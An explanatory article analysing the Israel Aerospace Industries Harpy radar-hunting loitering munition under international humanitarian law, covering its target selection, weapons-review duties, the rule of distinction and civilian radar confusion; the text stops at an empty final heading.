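# The Israel Aerospace Industries Harpy under international humanitarian law

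## How does the Harpy choose a target, and which rules apply to it?

The Harpy is an expendable armed drone for destroying radars. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed it in the 1980s to breach enemy air defences, which depend on radar to find and track aircraft. It flies to a set area, searches for radar signals that match a stored list, and dives on the transmitter with an explosive warhead, without anyone approving that particular target.

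Weapons like the Harpy are called loitering munitions because they can circle an area before diving on a target. Most have an operator connected by radio, but the Harpy does not need one. This makes it the usual example of an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. No treaty bans or mentions the Harpy, so whether an army may use it depends on the general rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how armed conflicts are fought.

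According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Israel developed the Harpy by drawing on its 1982 war in Lebanon, where it had used anti-radiation missiles and decoy drones against air defences with great success. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States started similar projects in the early 1990s but cancelled them, partly because of cost and technical problems and partly because of unease about autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times.

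### One flight, step by step

Before launch, human planners set the area in which the Harpy may attack and its route there. They also set the emitter library, a stored list of radar signatures that the weapon compares with the signals it receives. The planners thus choose a class of targets and an area, but they do not need to know where any individual radar is. IAI advertises this as a selling point.

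The Harpy launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies to the target area by GPS or along a programmed route. There it switches on a radio-frequency seeker that only receives signals. A radar has to transmit to work, and its transmissions reveal its position. The seeker can detect only radar emitters, meaning radars that are transmitting.

Radars differ in their frequency and in the length and spacing of their pulses, so a signal can identify the type of radar that sent it. According to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a working paper in international law, the Harpy checks each signal against the library and commits to attack any emitter that matches, without further human confirmation. In a NATO operation planned in advance, people check that each candidate target is lawful, approve it, and identify it again before they fire. With a weapon like the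 Harpy, according to Sari, a positive match replaces that validation and approval. If several listed radars are transmitting, programmed priorities may determine which one the weapon attacks. SIPRI adds that it should move on to secondary targets if it cannot find the preferred ones.

The Harpy dives at the radar, vertically if necessary, according to IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025). If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack and resumes circling. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) bases its account of this function on IAI's own description. A radar crew's natural defence against a missile that homes on its signal is to switch off, but this is less effective against a weapon that can wait for hours. The abort function protects the mission, and any benefit to civilians is accidental. The seeker detects only radio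 signals, so the Harpy would not break off its attack if a bus pulled up beside the radar.

This account of how the Harpy chooses a target rests largely on the manufacturer's marketing and on reports derived from it. Watts and Bode call their entries indicative because they have neither watched tests of these weapons nor used them. They also record that IAI developed a datalink for the Harpy so that people could designate targets remotely, so some Harpys may allow more human involvement than "fully autonomous" suggests. IAI's brochure gives no error rate or figure for how closely a signal must match.

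### Three weapons called Harpy

Published figures for range and endurance disagree, partly because they describe different aircraft under one name. The original Harpy entered service in the early 1990s. In 2016 IAI announced the Harpy NG (New Generation), which combines a new seeker with the airframe of a sister weapon, the Harop. The airframe lets it fly farther, higher and longer than the original. The new seeker also covers much lower frequencies, because newer air-defence radars had begun using them. Trade reports give the seeker's coverage as 2–18 gigahertz for the original and 0.8–18 gigahertz for the NG.

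SIPRI and Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, a news story on the launch, both give the Harpy NG an endurance of nine hours. Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) gives it about six hours of loitering. Both figures could be right if the flight out takes the other three hours, although SIPRI applies the nine hours to loitering itself. The figure of about two and a half hours is for the original Harpy, which would take 2.7 hours to cover its range of 500 kilometres at its top speed of 185 kilometres per hour. This is a minimum, because the aircraft has no reason to circle at top speed.

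The Harpy's range is less clear. Watts and Bode, citing IAI's website, list a range of 200 kilometres and an endurance of nine hours for "the Harpy" without separating the versions. An aircraft that flew only 200 kilometres in nine hours would average 22 kilometres per hour, which is too slow for the Harpy, so the 200 kilometres must be the distance from the launcher and not the distance flown. The 500 kilometres given for the original version may well be the distance flown.

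The Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, is a smaller weapon with both a camera and a radar seeker. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) lists its flight time as one hour, but IAI's website lists at least 80 minutes. According to the website, users can choose between operator control and fully autonomous operation.

| Version | Range | Endurance | What the seeker detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, original | 200 or 500 km, probably measured differently | About 2.5 hours at top speed | Radar signals, 2–18 GHz |
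| Harpy NG | Longer than the original; 200 km if the figure in Watts and Bode is for this version | About 6 hours of loitering (Defense Update) or 9 hours (SIPRI) | Radar signals, 0.8–18 GHz |
| Mini Harpy | 100 km | 1 hour (IAI brochure) or at least 80 minutes (IAI website) | Radar signals and camera images |

The difference between two and a half and nine hours of flight time matters more legally than any other figure here. A planner who launches a Harpy NG may have to judge what conditions on the ground will be up to nine hours later.

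### Two close relatives

Armed forces used missiles that home on radar signals long before the Harpy, and those missiles have caused far less legal argument. One example is the American HARM, or High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *AGM-88 HARM* gives its range as 48 kilometres or more. At over 1,200 kilometres per hour, the missile covers 48 kilometres in less than two and a half minutes, which leaves it no time to search for a target. A pilot who fired one without a radar in front of it would waste it, so the pilot picks a radar first and the seeker only improves the aim.

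The HARM's seeker can be as sophisticated as the Harpy's. The two weapons differ in how long they search and how large an area they cover, but only by degree. Sari notes that a homing missile begins to fall into the Harpy's category if a crew fires it on settings wide enough for it to attack any radar of a given type within a search area.

Some news reports confuse the Harpy with the Harop, which was developed from it. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions* describes the Harop as having an electro-optical sensor (a camera) instead of the Harpy's radio-frequency seeker. The operator watches the video, picks a target and orders the attack. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises "man-in-the-loop attack" and says that the operator can call off the attack.

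According to SIPRI, the Harop and the Harpy NG each have two modes, one with an operator and one fully autonomous, and the autonomous mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. IAI, the manufacturer, describes the Harop as operator-controlled and the NG simply as autonomous. IAI's account of the Harop is more convincing, at least for the model now on sale, because that model has only a camera and cannot home in on a radar signal. It remains unclear whether the NG also has a mode with an operator.

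### What is known about its use in war

Very little is known about the Harpy's use in combat. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for it without naming a conflict, and the Harop brochure uses the same phrase. At least five countries have bought or fielded the Harpy: Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey. Defense Update also lists Chile. This does not show that any of them has used it, and the Harpy entry in Watts and Bode records no attack.

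The documented strikes were made with the Harop, not the Harpy. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six targets that included artillery, air-defence systems and a bus carrying volunteers. An Armenian spokesman said seven people died on the bus. SIPRI reports that operators controlled those attacks. Azerbaijan used Harops again in the 2020 war to destroy air defences.

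In May 2025 India struck air-defence radars in Pakistan, the type of target IAI built the Harpy to attack. Pakistan's military identified Indian drones it had shot down as Harops. India may also have used Harpys, but it is not possible to tell from a radar strike alone which of the two weapons was used.

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) relied on the International Committee of the Red Cross to conclude that it remained unclear whether anyone had fielded systems such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. This reflects a lack of public evidence and does not show that such attacks never happened. The legal debate about the Harpy therefore concerns what the weapon is built to do, since there is no confirmed autonomous strike to examine.

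### The rules on attacks

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel never joined it, nor did India or Turkey; China and South Korea did. This matters less than it might, because states accept most of these rules as customary law, which binds countries outside the treaty too. (The treaty's separate duty to review new weapons, in Article 36, is a different matter.)

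Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which allows the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles during a war easily meets both conditions. But the test applies to the individual object at the time of the attack, and a match with the Harpy's signal library identifies only a type of signal, in a frequency range that civilian radars also use.

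If an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a school or a house, for military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that the enemy is not. This presumption's status as customary law is less settled than that of the other rules here.

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, and attacks whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An artillery crew that fires blindly into a town violates the first part of the ban even if its gun is accurate. The Harpy raises questions under this article because its crew can launch it without a specific radar in mind.

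An attack on a genuine military objective can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack that kills some civilians can therefore be lawful, depending on what the attacker could expect beforehand. Someone planning to bomb a known address has to estimate who will be inside, whereas a Harpy planner has to estimate civilian harm but does not know when the Harpy will strike and may not know where the radar is.

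Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. A Harop operator can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact. A Harpy crew can do so only with a working link to the weapon, and IAI sells the Harpy as "fire and forget".

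All of these duties fall on the parties to the conflict and the people who act for them, not on the seeker. The commander who approves the search area, the staff who compile the library and the officer who orders the launch can each breach them. Proportionality applies only to attacks on military objectives, so operators must verify the target first. Sari concludes that they cannot complete the proportionality assessment at launch unless they have fully verified the target by then.

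## Who must review the Harpy's legality, and what must a review show?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state that has joined the treaty to check whether a new weapon is legal before fielding it. Lawyers call this a weapons review. The state must determine whether using the weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it applies to states that buy weapons as well as those that design them.

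*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2006) counts any weapon that a state is acquiring for the first time as new. A country buying its first Harpy today would therefore have to review it, even though the design dates from the 1980s, and should do so before signing the contract.

The review covers both the weapon's design and how armed forces expect to use it, because the same weapon can be lawful in one use and unlawful in another. It doesn't have to cover every possible misuse, such as an officer deliberately adding a civilian airport's radar to the emitter library, since people can misuse almost anything. But it must cover launching a Harpy without knowing where the enemy's radars are, because IAI advertises the weapon for exactly that. This use most needs review, and a reviewer who assumed planners always knew the radar's position would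 leave it out.

### Which users have to do it

Only two of the Harpy's reported users, South Korea and China, are parties to Additional Protocol I. They joined in 1982 and 1983, well before the Harpy entered service, so Article 36 already applied to both when they bought it. Israel, India and Turkey are not parties. Neither is the United States, which signed the treaty in 1977 but never ratified it.

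Whether those four countries have a duty to review weapons depends on customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that custom requires every state to review a new weapon before using it. They accepted that there was no consensus on a similar duty to review new methods of warfare, meaning tactics and procedures. They also thought that a treaty party has to begin its review while it is still studying the weapon, whereas other states only have to make sure that the weapon is lawful before they use it. The ICRC reasons that because states may not use illegal weapons, a responsible state has to check its weapons, so the duty "arguably" applies to all states.

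The evidence for a customary duty looks weaker than Schmitt and Thurnher suggest. Custom arises from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and few states are known to review weapons. Boulanin (2015), in the SIPRI paper *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, put the number with a known review mechanism at 12 to 15 of the treaty's 174 parties. Others may review weapons informally, but this is little practice to support a rule that binds states outside the treaty. The ICRC's logical argument doesn't depend on state practice. It gives Israel, India and Turkey a good reason to check the Harpy's legality, but it doesn't show that they must follow any particular procedure.

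The doubt about tactics could matter a great deal for the Harpy, because many of its legal problems depend on how large an area it searches and what else is transmitting there. But Schmitt and Thurnher say that even states outside the treaty should review a weapon in light of its envisaged use.

### Is the Harpy unlawful by design?

Because no treaty bans the Harpy, a reviewer applies the general prohibitions. One forbids weapons that cause combatants injury or suffering with no military purpose. The Harpy carries an ordinary explosive warhead, which raises no special problem under this rule. Palladyne AI, the American company that now markets the Harpy in the United States, lists the warhead at 16 to 32 kilograms.

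The prohibition on indiscriminate weapons is more difficult. Two of the tests in Article 51(4) apply to the weapon itself: whether anyone can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether its user can limit its effects.

The Harpy passes the test on effects fairly easily. Schmitt and Thurnher's examples of weapons that fail it are a contagious disease and malware likely to spread into civilian networks. A Harpy may explode in the wrong place, but it explodes only once and the damage doesn't spread from there.

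The Harpy can be directed at a specific military objective. Suppose intelligence staff find an air-defence radar in an empty desert, draw a small search area around it, and load only that radar's signature. The Harpy is then aimed at one military objective, much as a HARM would be. Under Article 51(4), the question is whether the weapon *cannot* be directed at such an objective, so one realistic use of this kind is enough to show that the Harpy is not indiscriminate by nature.

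Schmitt and Thurnher argue that very few autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, and that most would be unlawful only in certain uses. They compare autonomous weapons with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. The Scuds were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But the missile itself was not unlawful, because Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert. They also say that even a weapon that cannot tell civilian from military objects can be lawful where there are no civilians.

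Their argument doesn't make every Harpy lawful, though, because they judge a weapon by its intended use. In their view, an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it couldn't tell soldiers from civilians, even if it could also be used in a desert. By the same reasoning, a state that buys Harpys to search a busy coastline needs a more discriminating seeker than one that plans to use them over a desert. They also note that the standard rises as weapons improve. Many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, and a seeker that was good enough in 1990 might not pass a review now.

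According to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017), Germany requires a weapon to be lawful in a "sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios", so a single lawful use is not enough. The Harpy might well meet this standard against an enemy with many air-defence radars far from towns, but a reviewer would have to show this for real places.

Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board", although the Harpy had entered service about twenty years earlier and Israel had begun exporting it in the 1990s. The Harpy fits the Pentagon definition of an autonomous weapon that they used. But they also described any weapon that attacks "categories of targets that a human operator selects" as semi-autonomous, which fits the Harpy equally well. This overlap may explain their remark. Their legal argument still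 holds because it depends on what a weapon can do, not on when it was built. Their claim that a ban would be premature is weaker, because it rested partly on there being nothing yet to ban.

### How far the review should go

Schmitt and Thurnher would generally keep proportionality and precautions out of a weapons review, because both depend on the facts of a particular attack. The ICRC guide tells reviewers to consider proportionality as far as they can foresee it, and Boulanin adds precautions for autonomous weapons. The broader approach makes more sense for the Harpy because some of the relevant facts are the same on every flight, even though nobody can weigh an unknown attack in advance. A reviewer can establish before any launch that the seeker can't detect people standing next to a radar and that a crew without a datalink can't call off the attack.

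The answer doesn't have to be yes or no. A reviewing authority can ask for changes to the weapon or approve it with restrictions, which then go into the rules of engagement. In the Netherlands, Boulanin and Verbruggen found, the authority had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. For a weapon like the Harpy, which is lawful in some places and not in others, a conditional approval seems the natural result. (Limits on the search area and flight time are the obvious conditions.)

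Under the ICRC guide, reviewers should also consider the Martens clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons may fail this standard. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause only fills gaps in the law, and that modern law leaves few. In the Harpy's case, their argument is the stronger one, because the existing rules on attacks already cover strikes on radars.

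### The evidence a reviewer would need

The ICRC guide calls for data on the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism, but the law sets no minimum for either. Boulanin quotes a 2012 article by Backstrom and Henderson, *New Capabilities in Warfare*, which explains that no single pass/fail test can establish reliability. A test gives an estimate with a margin of error, and someone has to decide how much error is acceptable for the intended use.

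The most important number in a review of the Harpy is the false-match rate, which is how often the seeker mistakes another transmitter for a listed radar. Boulanin asks whether it would be enough for a weapon to identify the correct target 80 per cent of the time. If the Harpy simply failed to notice a fifth of the listed radars, those misses wouldn't endanger civilians, whereas false matches would. A seeker that accepts looser matches also tends to detect more listed radars and mistake more other transmitters for them, so a good detection rate alone is little evidence that the weapon is legal.

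Small error rates add up when the Harpy searches a large area. Suppose, for illustration, that each unlisted radar has a 1 per cent chance of causing a false match, and that the Harpy detects 20 of them on one flight. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 trials with no false matches.

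Even 300 trials without an error could mislead reviewers. If one model of ship's radar closely resembles a listed military radar, the seeker may confuse the two every time, and replaying a different ship's radar 300 times won't reveal the problem. Reviewers need tests with many types of civilian transmitter, including several at once, in roughly the mix the weapon would meet in the intended area.

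Reviewers also need to inspect the emitter library, because a seeker that works perfectly will still attack the wrong thing if an entry is wrong. They should know who compiled the entries, how old the intelligence behind them is, whether any civilian radar shares a listed signature, and who has authority to change the list before launch.

A reviewer would also want to see how late in its dive the Harpy can still break off if the radar stops transmitting, and whether it might switch to a similar signal nearby. Other tests should cover the loss of GPS, which could take the Harpy outside its search area, and what happens to the warhead if the fuel runs out before the Harpy finds a target. Boulanin warns that a flight-control failure caused by a software error or cyber-attack could crash a loitering munition into a populated area.

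The Harpy should be easier to test than many newer weapons. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that there was still no reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomous features, especially adaptive ones. According to IAI, the Harpy compares signals with a fixed list, so engineers can play recorded signals to the seeker and see which ones it accepts. IAI doesn't publish the results, which makes the seeker harder for outsiders to assess.

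### When the weapon or its owner changes

Under the ICRC guide, a state that modifies a weapon after its first review should review it again. Schmitt and Thurnher would require this for any significant modification. The Harpy NG's seeker seems to be a clear case, because it receives lower frequencies that the old seeker couldn't, and tests of the old seeker can't show how the new one handles them.

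It is less clear whether updates to the Harpy's radar library need legal review. Each new entry changes what the Harpy will attack, but armed forces have to update the library as enemies change their radars, and a full review of every entry would be unworkable. A sensible compromise would be for the reviewer to approve a procedure for routine updates, and to conduct a new review when an entry covers a new type of radar or one with close civilian equivalents. This would be consistent with practice in Belgium, which reopens reviews when new information becomes available, and in the Netherlands, where the authority can require a new review after a set period.

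The ICRC guide says that a purchasing state must make its own assessment and cannot rely on the manufacturer or on another state's evaluation. A separate review matters because South Korea and China have treaty obligations that Israel doesn't, and each country has its own likely battlefields and emitter library. An Israeli finding that the Harpy is lawful against one neighbour's radars would be of little help in judging its use along Korea's crowded coasts.

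Test data is easier to share than legal conclusions. Belgium may use other states' test results, and Boulanin suggests that buyers who can't afford their own tests could have the manufacturer run them under agreed conditions. But he warns that governments may not want to share such data, and that software code is likely to stay classified.

According to the ICRC guide, states do not have to publish the findings of their weapons reviews, although treaty parties must share their review procedures with one another. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the procedures of nine countries, but none of the Harpy's five reported users is among them. The lack of published findings therefore does not show whether those users reviewed the weapon, or how thoroughly.

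### The American licence

The United States may be the next country to face these questions. On 8 June 2026, Palladyne AI (2026) and IAI announced that Palladyne would manufacture, integrate and market the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US Department of War. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Aerospace Industries, Palladyne AI to team up to sell Harpy, Harop* reported that Palladyne would adapt the weapons to American requirements and make parts in the United States, while IAI would supply engineering support and key subsystems. Breaking Defense's *Palladyne AI partners with IAI to bring Israeli Harpy, Harop drones* (2026) reported that the licence is exclusive and that the first goal was the Army's Long-Range Precision Munition competition that autumn.

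A US government decision to buy the Harpy would call for an American legal review, though a licence between two companies is not a government purchase. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that Pentagon policy, as of 2013, required an authorized attorney to review any intended acquisition of a weapon. Autonomous weapons needed one review before formal development and another before fielding, in addition to the senior approvals required by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

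Those reviews could be fairly narrow. Under the Air Force instructions that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, reviewers consider whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it can be directed at a specific military objective. The desert example would probably be enough for the Harpy to pass all three tests. Asking how American forces intended to use the Harpy would produce more useful evidence, such as false-match rates among civilian signals.

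American policy may also be changing. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, reported that a presidential memorandum had ordered a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails on military AI. The general requirement for legal review is older than those guardrails, since the acquisition directive Schmitt and Thurnher cite dates from 2003.

Palladyne's plan to add new AI swarming software to the Israeli drones, which Breaking Defense reported, is a better reason for a thorough review. If the software lets Harpys share target information, one that mistakes a civilian radar for a target could send several others to the same radar. Tests of a single Harpy wouldn't reveal this, so reviewers would have to test several together, including cases where one misidentifies a target or loses contact with the rest.

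## Does attacking only listed radar signals satisfy the rule of distinction?

There is a strong case that attacking only listed radar signals satisfies the rule of distinction if the emitter library lists only enemy air-defence radars. A radar that guides missiles at aircraft has no civilian use, so lawyers class it, like a tank or a warship, as a military objective by nature. A school, by contrast, becomes a military objective only if the enemy uses it, or intends to use it, for military action.

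The Harpy also finds its target by detecting radar transmissions, which are what make the target dangerous. A scrapped radar gives off no signal, so the Harpy would not detect it, whereas a weapon that recognised tanks by their shape might attack a wreck or a tank displayed as a war memorial.

Even the ICRC, which wants new limits on autonomous weapons, treats military radars as one of the easier cases. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use such weapons only against objects like missiles, military radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that these targets are significantly less likely to turn out to be civilian when struck. It contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is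 back in ordinary service when the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. Earlier drafts of the UN negotiating text contained that restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which campaigns for a treaty, makes a similar concession in its report *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023). Kayser and Pletsch warn that unintended objects can match a weapon's target profile, but add that this could be less of a concern with a narrow profile, such as the signal of an air-defence radar, than with a broad one, such as an object's weight.

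The library describes a class of radars, but the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. Even if everyone agrees that they are military objectives, this doesn't show that the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. International judges have taken the same approach. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the appeal judges refused to decide whether attacks were lawful from the character of the areas under fire, and instead looked at who was there in each incident.

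Sari also cites a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol, according to which forces may not attack if they have no information about a military objective's existence or whereabouts. The commentary isn't law, and a Harpy crew may well know that a missile battery is operating in a valley without knowing exactly where. But the commentary counts against sending Harpys over a region merely to find out whether any targets are there.

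### Which checks people make, and which the weapon makes

Sari divides target verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective (legal characterization), and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those checks. For a Harpy launched at a radar whose position nobody knows, the work divides roughly like this:

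| Part of verification | People, before launch | The Harpy, in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collect intelligence on enemy radars and on civilian transmitters in the area | Detects signals in the search area |
| Assessing reliability | Check the intelligence behind each library entry and set how close a match must be | Compares each signal with the library at that setting |
| Legal characterization | Decide that the listed radars are military objectives | None |
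| Confirming the individual target | None | Treats a particular emitter as one of the listed radars |

Sari considers the Harpy's role in distinguishing targets modest. It confirms a target by its radar signal, the feature that defines the target class, so it doesn't need to judge separately what the object is. It also attacks as soon as it finds a match, so it doesn't have to track the target for long. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. The SPICE-250 uses learned features to recognise targets in camera images. If an army sent such a bomb to search for several kinds of vehicle, the bomb would have to classify each object by its appearance, choose a target and track it until impact.

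The comparison is fair, but Sari goes too far in calling the Harpy's cue a "hostile emission". A signal can identify a type of radar but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine both operate the S-300 air-defence system, for example, so a library entry for an S-300 radar could match batteries on either side. A radar signature is a closer approximation of the intended target than most target profiles, but, as Bode and Watts note, any target profile is only a technical approximation of what the user intends to strike.

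A Harpy strike on a civilian radar wouldn't by itself prove that anyone had broken the duty to verify. The states that negotiated the Protocol rejected wording that would have required attackers to *ensure* that their targets were military, and instead required them to do everything feasible to verify it. An investigator would therefore ask what the planners could have found out about the area and the seeker, and how they used that information.

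### A civilian radar that resembles a listed one

Many civilian radars transmit on frequencies that the Harpy's seeker covers. The bands below follow the frequency allocations of the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for radio and telecommunications), the International Maritime Organization's standards for ships' radars, and US government practice for air traffic and weather radars.

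| Civilian radar | Typical frequencies | Original Harpy (2–18 GHz) | Harpy NG (0.8–18 GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range air traffic radar | About 1.2–1.4 GHz | Outside its range | Within range |
| Airport surveillance radar | 2.7–2.9 GHz | Within range | Within range |
| Weather radar | 2.7–3.0 GHz or about 5.6 GHz | Within range | Within range |
| Ship's navigation radar | 2.9–3.1 GHz and 9.2–9.5 GHz | Within range | Within range |

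The Harpy NG upgrade made the problem somewhat larger, because the lower frequencies it added include those used by long-range civilian air traffic radars.

Radars that share a band can still have different signatures, though. Suppose an air-defence radar and a ship's radar both transmit at 3 gigahertz, but the first sends 300 long pulses a second and the second sends 2,000 short ones. A seeker that measures the pulses should easily distinguish them. The table therefore shows which civilian radars the Harpy could detect, but not which ones it would attack.

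The main danger is a library entry that is too broad. Many modern military radars vary their frequency and pulse spacing, partly to make them harder to jam or recognise, so an entry for one has to cover a range of values. That range may include the values of a civilian radar.

Even a seeker that matched signals perfectly could not reliably tell a patrol boat from a fishing boat if both carried the same model of radar. This can happen because navies and coastguards fit ordinary commercial navigation radars to many of their vessels. The planner would have to leave that model out of the library, or choose an area with no civilian shipping.

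The enemy may also cause false matches on purpose. Kayser and Pletsch expect armed forces to try to trick autonomous weapons into attacking civilian objects. To trick a Harpy, they could simply put a transmitter that imitates a listed radar on the roof of a block of flats. The transmitter might be a military objective, since it would be there to protect real radars, but the flats wouldn't be. Sari cites an expert manual on air and missile warfare under which attackers should take enemy disinformation into account when they verify targets.

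### A military radar in civilian use

The seeker can also identify a radar correctly and still lead the Harpy to a civilian object, because civilians sometimes use military radars. For more than a decade, US government researchers in Oklahoma studied storms with a type of radar antenna built for warships, on loan from the Navy. They paired it with a transmitter based on one from a weather radar, so its signal may not have resembled a warship's. But if an air force gave a complete surveillance radar to a civilian weather service or airport, the signal might stay much the same.

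It is debatable whether a former military radar now used only to track rain is still a military objective "by nature". Its military origin isn't enough, because Article 52(2) also requires that destroying it offer a definite military advantage at the time, which it normally wouldn't. The risk that a listed radar now serves civilians is probably small for radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, which have little civilian use, and larger for general surveillance radars.

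### A radar with civilian and military users

Dual-use radars are more common. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Air Force share long-range radars around the country's borders. Controllers use them to keep airliners apart, and the military uses the same antennas to watch for intruders. In a war, an enemy could argue that this military use made such a radar a military objective.

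But if the air force stopped taking the data, the radar would lose its status as a military objective, unless there was good evidence that the military intended to use it again. (An intended future use is what the law means by an object's "purpose".)

The Harpy can't detect whether a civilian radar has been put to military use, because the radar's signal is the same whether its data goes only to an airport or also to an air-defence headquarters. The ICRC position paper argues more generally that an object's status by purpose or use depends on contextual cues that are hard to include in generalized target profiles. This seems right for dual-use radars, and a better seeker wouldn't solve the problem.

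Planners therefore have to establish the status of each dual-use radar separately and keep checking it. According to Sari, the British military manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves. Under Danish and Norwegian guidance, the duty to verify an object continues after it is put on an approved list.

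Sari's claim that the operator completes the legal characterization before launch is true only if every radar of the listed type is a military objective, as with the radars of a mobile missile system. Some radars of a dual-use type may be military objectives in a given week while others are not, so the practical answer is to keep dual-use types out of the library. Large air traffic radars rarely move, so an army with a lawful reason to destroy one can usually find it, check how the enemy is using it, and aim another weapon at that site.

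### How much doubt is acceptable?

The presumption of civilian use in Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", which include an airport radar but not a missile-guidance radar. It is less clear whether the presumption applies when a signal could come from either, because the attacker doesn't yet know what kind of object is emitting it. The duty to verify the target still applies, even if a planner argues that the presumption only protects schools and houses.

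States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari's survey, Britain presumes that an object is civilian only if there is substantial doubt about its status, while Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out "mere speculation". Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, but many lawyers reject this as unrealistic in war. Sari prefers a sliding standard that depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

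Sari argues that a machine can apply the rule on doubt by not attacking whenever its confidence in a match is too low. This is correct but incomplete, because the probability that the target is military depends on how many civilian radars are nearby as well as on confidence in the match.

Suppose the Harpy recognises a listed radar 90 per cent of the time and wrongly matches 1 per cent of civilian radars. If the search area contains one listed radar and 20 civilian ones, all transmitting, a search would produce an average of 0.9 correct matches and 0.2 false ones, so about 82 per cent of matches would be correct (0.9 ÷ 1.1). With 100 civilian radars, there would be an average of one false match, and only about 47 per cent of matches would be correct (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

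The numbers are invented, but they show that the same seeker on the same setting could meet Norway's test over a thinly populated plain and fail it near a busy port. Both figures would be lower if the listed radar were off for part of the flight. A commander therefore needs an estimate of the civilian radars in the area to judge the setting.

### Missiles that hit the wrong radar

Radar-homing missiles have hit the wrong target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American F-16 fired a HARM at the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery south of Najaf, reportedly after the radar had locked on to the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. In April 1972, during the Vietnam War, two American Shrikes, an older type of radar-homing missile, struck the US warship *Worden* in the Gulf of Tonkin and killed a sailor.

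Both incidents show that a missile can home accurately on a radar that its own side never meant to attack. The Patriot case also shows that a human decision does not always prevent this, since the pilot chose to fire. A radar signal detected from a distance is poor evidence of whose radar it is, whether a person or a computer interprets it.

Neither incident is much evidence of how often a Harpy would make such a mistake. The missiles had different seekers from the Harpy's, and aircrews launched them during combat. Both targets were military, so neither attack involved misidentifying a civilian radar as a military one. The attacks also didn't break the rule of distinction, because it doesn't protect an army's own military equipment. The F-16 pilot could, at least in principle, ask over the radio whether friendly batteries were nearby, a safeguard that a Harpy lacks.

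### Do possible errors make the weapon unlawful?

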